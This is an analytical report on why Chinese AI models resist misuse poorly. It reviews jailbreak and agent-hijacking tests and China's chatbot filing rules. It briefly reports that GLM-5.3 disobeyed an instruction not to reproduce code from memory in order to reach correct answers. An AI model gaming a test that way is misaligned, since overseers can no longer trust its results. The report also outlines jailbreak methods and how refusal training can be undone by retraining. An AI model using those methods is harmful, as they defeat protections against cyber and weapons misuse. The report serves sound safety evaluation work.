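# Why Chinese AI models have weak misuse safeguards: low safety investment or different priorities

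## What is a misuse safeguard, and what would each explanation predict?

Chinese companies make some of the world's most downloaded AI language models. Tests by governments, non-profit groups and other companies find that the leading Chinese models are easier to misuse for cyberattacks or weapons work than the best-protected American models. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations or the development of exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a way in).

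Observers disagree about why Chinese AI models have weak misuse safeguards. Chinese developers may spend too little on safety, or they may focus their safety spending on other harms, and both could be true of the same company.

A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model to do serious harm. The debate is mainly about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

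### Which safeguards survive a download

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine how it answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. A hosted service is a model that the developer runs on its own machines and users reach through an app or a programming interface (API). Some safeguards are part of the weights, so they are included when someone downloads the model. Others are programs and people around a running model, which the download does not include.

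The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews many safeguards of both kinds and finds that each can fail, so a developer may need several at once.

Developers can begin protecting against misuse before training by removing material such as exploit code or virology papers from the data, so that the model never learns the skill. Bengio and colleagues report that this works better on a broad field of knowledge than on a narrow behaviour. Filtering the huge multilingual collections that models train on is also hard, because it costs money, makes mistakes and can lower the quality of the remaining text. Where filtering works, anyone who downloads the model gets one that lacks the knowledge and would have to teach it back. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing offensive material a good balance between cost and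 effect, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Developers can also try to suppress knowledge after training, which is called unlearning, but current algorithms are fragile.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. People rate sample answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they rate well. A team then writes jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to answer what it has learned to refuse) and trains the model against those too. This last step never ends, because developers need concrete examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. For example, they put the request into Morse code or Swahili, or split it into innocent-looking questions over several conversations. One crowdsourcing project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on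 leading models. So a model can refuse a plainly worded request and still answer a slightly cleverer version. The effects of refusal training are stored in the model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can undo them with a little more training on harmful examples.

A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against misuse, though they need extra computing power. Account monitoring checks a user's conversations for signs of malicious use so that the developer can close the account, but some misuse is hard to spot and enforcement can shut out honest safety researchers. Restricted access limits who can use a model. For example, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic offers its Mythos Preview model only to selected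 organisations for defensive security work.

Filters, monitoring and restricted access all depend on the developer running the model. Someone running a private copy can avoid the developer's filters and has no account to suspend, and the developer cannot recall the file. A December 2026 policy at DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, requires the company to test any model it is considering releasing for download with service-level safeguards removed, because outsiders could run it that way, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Approval for the website or API does not extend to the download, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

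The largest open-weight models are a middle case. They have trillions of parameters, so few people can run one at home, and a copy may well end up on another company's servers, with that company's filters or with none. The podcast host Nathan Labenz heard this point several times during two weeks in China in July 2026. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he describes a widespread assumption that other businesses will build services around the weights, and that the service is therefore what should be judged.

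The same ambiguity makes the tests harder to interpret. In several Chinese apps, Labenz watched an answer to a sensitive question start to appear and then be replaced by a refusal. The model had produced the answer, and a separate monitor had removed it. That monitor is absent when a tester downloads the weights and may or may not be present in the developer's API.

### The developers

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Seven companies matter most for the question of safeguards.

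- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that became famous with its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek describes itself as a research team exploring AGI (artificial general intelligence) with an open-source approach.
- Moonshot AI is the start-up that makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a start-up that makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax is a start-up that launched its M4 flagship in December 2026.
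- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, which in September 2025 became the most downloaded family of language models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes the Hy models.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot.

Meinhardt and colleagues note that the smaller developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, have tighter limits on computing power and each concentrate on a single flagship model, while Alibaba has its own cloud business and can maintain a whole range of models.

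### Investment and priorities

Safety investment is the staff, money, computing power and release time that a developer gives to safety work of any kind. Priorities are the harms it tries hardest to prevent with that effort. In symbols, the effort *E* that a firm puts into preventing a harm *h* is

*E*(*h*) = *I* × *s*(*h*),

where *I* is its total safety investment and *s*(*h*) is the share that goes to *h*.

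Two firms with very different safety investment may look equally weak to a tester who sends only cyberattack and weapons requests. For example, one hypothetical firm might have 100 safety staff, with 90 on content control (blocking politically sensitive, illegal or socially harmful text) and 10 on cyberattacks and weapons, while another has 12 safety staff, with 10 on cyberattacks and weapons. The first firm invests about eight times as much, but the test measures the product of total investment (*I*) and the share spent on the tested harm (*s*), which can be small because either factor is small. Testing another harm helps show which factor is responsible. If the larger firm's political filter catches nearly everything, its total investment is unlikely to be tiny.

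Real firms are less clear-cut than this, partly because work on one harm can help with others. A firm that already monitors every answer could probably add weapons topics for much less than it spent building the monitor, so leaving them out suggests different priorities. But cyber and biology are harder to police than a list of forbidden subjects. A question about weak points in a country's defences against biological attack may come from a student, a health official or an attacker, and the wording alone is often not enough to tell which.

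Published safety reports are also a poor measure of safety investment. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 31 of 857 Chinese model releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which adds that companies could have tested privately. DeepSeek may have done so. DIGITIMES relays a report from unnamed sources that the company quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks.

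### Four explanations

One explanation is economic. A fast follower reaches a given level of capability months after the leaders, at lower cost. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations keep placing Chinese models months behind. American export controls limit the chips Chinese firms can buy. Safety work competes with the next model for chips and engineers, and a filter uses some computing power in every conversation.

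Trailing the leaders also gives a developer a reason not to worry about misuse. Labenz compares the Chinese start-ups to Meta a few years ago, which released weights roughly a year behind the leaders and could reason that any disaster possible at that level of capability would already have happened. This is an argument about what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the amount by which a release raises the danger beyond what existing models already pose. If the leaders' models spent that year behind filters and account monitoring, though, the absence of a disaster is weaker evidence that a comparable model without those protections is safe. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in marginal risk can accumulate into a large one.

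Under the open-release explanation, a Chinese developer could spend as much on safety and care as much about misuse as an American one and still end up with weaker protection, because released weights don't include the outer layers of safeguards. Meinhardt and colleagues write that Chinese firms publish weights because researchers gain credibility abroad, outside developers adopt and improve the models, and each permissive release puts pressure on competitors. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had argued strongly for closed models, published weights in June 2025. If this explanation is right, American open-weight models should show much the same weakness.

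Chinese regulation may also explain the weak safeguards. Labenz says the rules apply to services offered to the public, with little attention to the models themselves, and that companies deal with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), weekly or even daily. If so, developers would work hardest on what the CAC checks, which is mainly content. The US government's 2025 analysis of DeepSeek seems to fit this prediction. *DeepSeek has seen global surge despite model risks, US CAISI analysis says* (Whitford, 2025) summarizes its findings as security vulnerabilities and alignment with Communist Party messaging. The match with party messaging may not reflect deliberate effort, though, because a model could pick up official phrasing from Chinese text without developers working on it.

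The last explanation is that Chinese developers and officials may see catastrophic misuse as less likely or less urgent than their American counterparts do, or as the state's job to handle. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes AI safety in China as a potential policy priority, secondary to faster economic growth. Labenz found officials and researchers comfortable with open weights partly because the state can pressure cloud providers inside China and have a model delisted. No other government could do this once the weights have spread worldwide. However, the leadership of one large technology company insisted to him that it does care about CBRN risks, though it would probably have told a visiting American this whatever it believed.

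### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the prediction of each explanation taken alone.

| Observation | Follower economics | Open release | Content-centred regulation | Different view of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of plain harmful requests | Fair, since basic refusal training is cheap; worse at poorer firms | Fair in the original weights, gone in altered copies | Good for harms the rules stress, patchy for cyber and CBRN | Poor for cyber and CBRN, even at rich firms |
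| Resistance to jailbreaks | Poor, though better at the richest firms | Poor in a download, good on the hosted service | Good on political topics, poor on cyber and CBRN | Poor on cyber and CBRN at every firm |
| Quality of political censorship | Only as good as the law demands | Good on the hosted service, weaker in the weights | Thorough | No prediction |
| Safeguards on the hosted service | Thin, since filters use scarce computing power | Close to those of closed American services | Strong political filters, few for cyber and CBRN | Few for cyber and CBRN |
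| Behaviour when capability or official demands rise | Gains as revenue grows or the firm nears the frontier | Firms hold back weights; published ones stay weak | Quick change after an order, little before it | Change after evidence of danger, with or without an order |

All four explanations predict that cyber and weapons jailbreaks will work on a downloaded Chinese model. This is probably the most commonly reported finding about these models, but it is almost no help in choosing between the explanations.

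Political censorship is better evidence for telling the explanations apart. A firm that censors political content thoroughly but has weak weapons safeguards probably has some safety resources. It could still be a poor firm that did what the law requires first and then ran out of money, so this evidence is strongest for companies the size of Alibaba or Tencent.

The hosted service is the best place to test the open-release explanation, because the developer controls every layer there. If the API is as permissive as the downloaded model, open release cannot fully explain the weak safeguards. But this prediction is weaker than it looks in the table, because a firm that has already published the weights may skip the expense of filtering its own API. Filtering would add little protection, since an attacker can use another host.

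Follower economics implies that large firms should have better safeguards than start-ups, and Labenz did get the impression that large firms are more inclined to safety work. He was unsure whether this was because they can afford it or because they have more to lose with the government. The second reason would fit the regulatory explanation. Labenz also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average, and that without them most of the reported gap between American and Chinese companies would disappear. To the extent that he is right, neither Chinese rules nor Chinese beliefs can explain much of the weakness, because American firms share neither.

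The timing of changes should help show whether a developer was following a regulator's order or had changed its mind, but in 2026 the pressures arrived close together. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported analysts' warnings in July that a regulatory shift might be imminent as Chinese models approached the frontier. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and the Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. That month Moonshot also released Kimi K3.1 Pro, with reduced offensive ability. Z.ai had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned affected organisations of flaws before releasing the model's weights in August, two months before the ministry proposed its ban.

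## How weak are the safeguards, and compared with whom?

In a 2025 US government evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

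Those figures cover one Chinese company, two American ones and one kind of request. In 2026 testers looked at newer models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, and how bad the results look depends heavily on what the testers asked for.

### Requests that state a harmful purpose

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. For the cyber part, CAISI built 30 requests for help with tasks such as planning an attack, writing malicious code or getting past common defences. Every request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because security professionals do many of the same tasks for honest reasons. The testers sent each model the requests without a jailbreak, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model.

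GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. The testers also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, since a jailbroken model may give a useless answer. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. So a Chinese start-up's model resisted fairly well the kind of attack that had worked on DeepSeek's models nine months earlier. The two tests may not have used the same requests, so the results can't be compared exactly with the 94%.

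GLM-5.2 did worse on biology, where it answered sensitive questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI scored whether a model answered and how much detail it gave but did not check whether the answers were right, so a detailed wrong answer counts as much as an accurate one.

Other Chinese models refuse plain harmful requests but have very little resistance to attacks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API for the research non-profit FAR.AI. The model blocked every plain harmful request, but almost none once the team attacked it.

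Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, had similar results. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. However, at least one of Anthropic's methods requires altering the model's weights, which outsiders cannot do with Claude.

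Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", which seems a bit too strong. The safeguards were easy to get around, but the unaltered model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

Weak safeguards matter more for GLM-5.3 than for earlier Chinese models because it is much better at hacking. In Anthropic's tests it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. Other tests found a larger gap. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

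### Hacking tasks that state no purpose

The results look worse for Chinese models, and are harder to interpret, when testers hand over a hacking job without announcing any bad intention.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model receives a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and must build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages a model got through before it refused or a filter cut it off, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused within that limit, although it had turned down most openly malicious requests.

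In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which NIST published in July, Moonshot's safeguards similarly did not hinder the testing. Kimi K3 was only moderately good at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. In 41 exploit-building tasks, it never produced an exploit that ran arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models succeeded in about 20.

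The Kimi K3 test compares only capability, though people sometimes read it as a comparison of safeguards. The testers switched off the American companies' system-level safeguards to measure the most that those models could do, so there is no American figure to compare with the failure of Kimi K3's safeguards.

When SaferAI, a safety non-profit, ran GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own API, the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This seems to clash with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refuses most malicious cyber requests. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, didn't state a malicious purpose, and that GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a request states one.

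The security firm Irregular then tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks it had modelled on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 completed no scenario in the same suite, though it often got through the early stages. In August, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete one, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

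GLM-5.3's lack of refusals in 13 scenarios is weak evidence that its safeguards are worse than those of American models. Realtid reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon twelve of twelve. The tests were not identical, but a model that completes an attack cannot have refused it, so the versions of Astra and Argon that Irregular tested did not refuse much either. The models do differ in how people get access to them. American companies have mostly kept their strongest models on their own services, where they can restrict what users do, while anyone can download the version of GLM-5.3 that Irregular tested.

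Irregular also told GLM-5.3 explicitly not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. It may well ignore other restrictions that get in the way of an answer, including written instructions that a hosting company might add to limit misuse, such as "don't help with attacks on systems the user doesn't own". Irregular didn't test that instruction.

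### What the pattern implies about effort

Leading Chinese models now commonly refuse plain harmful requests, at least openly malicious cyber requests. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that Chinese developers do not care about misuse. A 100% refusal rate on plain requests would be surprising if nobody at DeepSeek had thought about weapons or cyberattacks.

Refusing obviously bad requests doesn't show much effort, however. Training a model to do so is among the easiest things a developer can do, and a model may partly pick up the habit without that training if its data includes answers from other models that refuse. Resistance to jailbreaks takes more work, because developers have to keep finding new attacks and training against them. DeepSeek seems to have trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro to refuse obviously bad requests but done little to make it resist jailbreaks. The results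 don't show why. DeepSeek may have lacked the people, or it may have thought the work wasn't worth doing for weights that anyone could retrain.

GLM-5.2 is more informative, because CAISI also measured how well it resists agent hijacking. An agent is a model that acts for its user with tools such as email, and hijacking means hiding instructions in the material the agent reads. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks through emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked on GLM-5.2. An automated search for new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, but fewer than against the American closed ones. In 2025, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions.

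Resisting hijacking takes much the same skills as resisting jailbreaks, so Z.ai has at least some of the staff and expertise that misuse safeguards need. In *E*(*h*) = *I* × *s*(*h*), hijacking is a second harm *h*, and a good score on it suggests that *I* is not tiny.

Hijacking also harms the paying customer. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' login details, which a business that had bought the agent would notice. When someone uses GLM-5.2 to attack a stranger, the harm falls on the stranger instead. Z.ai's model had solid hijacking defences but refused none of the exploit tasks, which looks to me more like a choice about where to put effort than a general lack of it. This is one model from one company, though, and GLM-5.2's fair resistance to cyber jailbreaks could be a side effect of the work on hijacking.

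Refusals on the exploit tasks are also hard to read as a sign of safety effort, because a model that refuses to build exploits is less useful to the people who defend computer systems. Fasano and colleagues note that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. Z.ai promotes its models for coding, so it has a commercial reason to allow security work. American companies can serve defenders and block others, for example by combining filters with restricted access for organisations they have checked, but this requires staff and a hosted service. A developer without these methods has to choose between refusing everyone and refusing nobody, and no test can show whether Z.ai made that choice deliberately or never considered it.

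### How much of the gap is OpenAI and Anthropic?

Nathan Labenz argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead in safeguards, though this is hard to check. He counts roughly 10 to 12 developers near the frontier in each of the United States and China. Without those two companies, he said on Cognitive Revolution, the American developers would keep only "a bit of an edge". He puts Google slightly ahead of the rest of the field.

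The published safeguard tests mostly can't settle this, because the only American models they include are from OpenAI and Anthropic. All four American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation came from those two companies, so the 94% and 8% that people quote as "Chinese" and "American" results compare DeepSeek with the two American companies with the best safeguards. CAISI's 2026 safeguard tests used GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus, and Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude. Google, xAI and Meta appear in none of these comparisons.

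Labenz relies on two sources that cover more of the field. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, whose team tests how well models resist jailbreaks, told him that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to break, that Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are much easier, and that Chinese models are easier still. The other source is a public risk monitor that Concordia AI runs from Beijing. It gives 47 frontier models a capability score and a safety score, covering cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of human control.

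Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, argued in a 2024 speech that safety should rise in step with capability. A developer that manages this moves along a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. In its monitor, Concordia finds that closed models, which are mostly American, sit on the line or a little above it, while open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, tend to fall below it.

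This supports Labenz only in part. Concordia's graph divides models into open and closed, so some of the apparent national difference may come from the decision to release weights. The scores are composites, and Labenz says he has not traced them back to what the models will and won't do. Gleave's ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between models are. If Gemini and Grok are much easier to break than Claude, and Chinese models only slightly easier still, then two companies do account for most of the gap. But the ranking would be the same if the larger drop were from Gemini and Grok to the Chinese models.

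The answer also depends on whether companies are weighted equally or by use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak works 10% of the time on the models of two American companies and 80% of the time on the models of ten others. The average across companies is about 68%, but if the two American companies have 70% of the users, the average weighted by use is 31%. Labenz says that the American lead is clearest when weighted by what people actually use, and that is probably the better measure of how exposed the public is. The company average is better for studying why Chinese developers protect their models less, because each company makes its own decisions.

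Another objection to the usual comparison is that it sets Chinese models beside more capable American ones, which need more protection. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI's cyber score for GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6's.

CAISI's safeguard tests included Opus 4.6 as it was publicly available at the time. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the American models tested, including Opus 4.6, so its lag of a few months doesn't explain the whole difference. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic may have improved the filters around Opus 4.6 after its release, and cyber skill is a rough guide to biology skill.

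The most useful missing test would be to ask Gemini 3.1 Pro CAISI's biology questions. Google is outside Labenz's pair of companies, and Irregular found GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability to be in a similar range to that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, though less reliable. If Gemini answered about as readily as GLM-5.2 did, Labenz's argument would look strong, but if it refused like Opus 4.6, the gap would be wider than he thinks.

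### Did the testers use weights or services?

CAISI tested the American models through cloud services, with the companies' filters on. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. CAISI acknowledges that testing the Chinese developers' own APIs might give different results, especially for safeguards.

| Test | Form of the Chinese model | American side of the safeguard comparison |
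|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights, no added filters | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, filters on |
| NIST on Kimi K3 | Tested before the planned release of the weights | None, since the American filters were off |
| SaferAI on GLM-5.2 | Z.ai's API | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Irregular on GLM-5.3, via Help Net Security | Officially released weights | None on identical tests |
| Fasano and colleagues on GLM-5.3 | Released model and altered copies | Claude, safeguards on |
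| Concordia's monitor | Developers' APIs where possible | Mostly closed models, among 47 in all |

CAISI's method is right for some purposes, since an attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 gets the bare model. But it's a poor measure of Z.ai's effort on safeguards, because it compares a complete American product, including its filters, with only the model from a Chinese product. Some of the difference in biology answers may come from the American filters.

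The few tests run through Chinese developers' own APIs suggest that these services don't make up for the models' weak safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused nothing when SaferAI tested it through Z.ai's service, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did badly through DeepSeek's. The evidence on Kimi K3 is less clear. Moonshot had not yet published the weights when the British and American testers reported, and the testers mention constraints from the way the model was hosted, so they may have used Moonshot's service. If so, that service added no effective barrier to exploit work.

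Safeguards can also differ between a developer's API and its consumer app, because the monitors that Labenz saw in Chinese apps may not run behind the APIs. Ordinary app users may therefore face stricter safeguards than these tests suggest. This difference is less likely to matter for a skilled attacker, who would want the API or the weights anyway.

### Who runs the tests?

CAISI's work on Chinese models has a political mandate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and to assess "adversary" AI systems. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI and Anthropic suits that message, although they are also the obvious choice for anyone who wants to compare with the best.

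The GLM-5.2 assessment gives some reason to trust its testers. It includes the hijacking result and notes that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less useful, findings that a team looking only for bad news about Chinese models would have had little reason to publish. It is also open about its methods and warns about APIs.

Anthropic has a more direct interest, since it competes with Z.ai, sells access to closed models and has been preparing to list its shares. A finding that a free Chinese rival is dangerous helps its business and supports its case for regulation. But Fasano and colleagues also reported that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, which is awkward for a company to say about a free competitor. Their bypass rates would be more convincing if an independent group reproduced them.

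Irregular is a commercial firm that also tests American models, as in *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Its business depends on companies and governments taking AI-driven attacks seriously, whichever country the model comes from. That might lead it to make models in general sound more dangerous, but it gives the firm no obvious reason to treat Chinese ones unfairly.

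Anthropic sponsors the podcast episode in which Labenz praises its safeguards, which could lead him to overstate the gap. He also describes himself as inclined to be conciliatory towards China, which could lead him to understate it.

Chinese assessors have little to gain from making Chinese models look bad, so their findings of weak safeguards are more persuasive. Concordia publishes its monitor in Chinese and English, and Labenz saw no sign that this caused it trouble. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry, tested misuse directly. Its November 2025 results, summarised in Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China, cover 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

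The detailed figures are worse than those ratings suggest. Requests in ordinary language gave people without expertise working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models resisted fewer than 40% of advanced attacks on their safeguards and 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious ends. CAICT warned that such models could enable large-scale automated cyberattacks.

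Chinese government researchers tested 15 models from three of the country's leading developers and found that most lacked adequate protection against cyber misuse. They did this months before GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 came out. They tested no American models, so the results don't show how American coding models would have done.

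## What do Chinese rules require developers to block?

A company must satisfy the CAC before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and most of what it has to demonstrate concerns forbidden content. CAICT can rate a model as high-risk, but its tests are voluntary, and a bad rating does not keep a model off the market.

### From finished model to public chatbot

The basic rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They apply to companies that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, through an app or an API. Article 4 lists what a service must avoid, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, the promotion of terrorism, and obscenity. It also covers discrimination, breaches of intellectual property,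 and harm to other people's health, reputation or privacy.

Providers are responsible for what their chatbots write, much as if they had published the text themselves. When they find illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Article 14 also contains a duty closer to a misuse safeguard. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report it. This would cover a criminal who writes ransomware with a chatbot, but only after the provider notices.

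Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot, must also go through a security assessment and a filing. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, worked out the procedure in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* from official documents and 2024 interviews with lawyers who had taken companies through it. The usual order is as follows.

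1. The company registers its algorithm, an older requirement that lawyers describe as largely a formality.
2. It tests its own training data, model and service, and writes up the results in a self-assessment report.
3. It submits the report with its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. It gives the provincial cyberspace office test accounts, so that officials can question the model before launch. If they don't like the answers, the company retrains the model and they try again, sometimes for several rounds.
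5. The national CAC completes the filing and publishes it, and the company displays the model's name and filing number in its product.

The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the documents to Beijing. The CAC has not published what it tests, though everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content to be the main concern. The lawyers also said the procedure kept changing, so details from 2024 may be out of date.

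Scholars disagree about whether this process is a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that many companies now only have to register their assessments with the local office. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. Until its model is accepted, though, the company has no product to sell. If Sheehan is right, the CAC could refuse to accept a chatbot that gives instructions for nerve agents without a new law.

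The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 filings by August 2024 and 1,245 by the end of October 2026, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a lighter registration with local offices, which is enough for a product that only calls a model someone else has filed. These figures count services rather than models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October 2026 alone, roughly two a day. Provincial offices and outside agencies may share the work, but it's hard to see how officials could examine each model in much depth at that rate.

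### Thirty-one risks and their pass marks

The company's self-assessment follows requirements written by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 first published them in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, replaced that document in November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and MiniMax helped to draft the standard.

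The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, obscenity, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
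| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

Before testing, the developer prepares a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly, and three banks of questions, updated monthly. One bank has at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out all 31 risks, another has at least 500 that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A model that refuses all questions about China to avoid political trouble would therefore fail.

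The developer then tests the model on questions drawn at random from the banks. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions from the large bank, and software checks its answers to at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of 300 it should answer.

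Suppose that a start-up tests a new chatbot and gets these invented results.

| Test | Pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers out of 1,000, checked by people | At least 900 | 931 | 958 | 950 |
| Clean answers out of 1,000, checked by software | At least 900 | 924 | 949 | 944 |
| Refusals out of 300 questions it should refuse | At least 285 | 276 | 294 | 289 |
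| Refusals out of 300 questions it should answer | At most 15 | 6 | 27 | 12 |
| Result | | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The first version of the start-up's model answers too many forbidden questions. The start-up trains it to be more cautious, and the second version refuses 27 harmless questions. The third version passes, after the developers balance refusing forbidden questions with answering harmless ones.

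The pass marks apply to the average over all the risks, so a model can do very badly on one risk and still pass. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 20 of the 500 questions in the refusal bank, so a random sample of 300 may contain only about 12 questions on any one of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 288 out of 300, or 96%, and pass. Averaging is a tolerable way to grade a chatbot's general behavior, but it would be a poor way to test for weapons risks, because a single complete and correct answer could be enough to do the damage.

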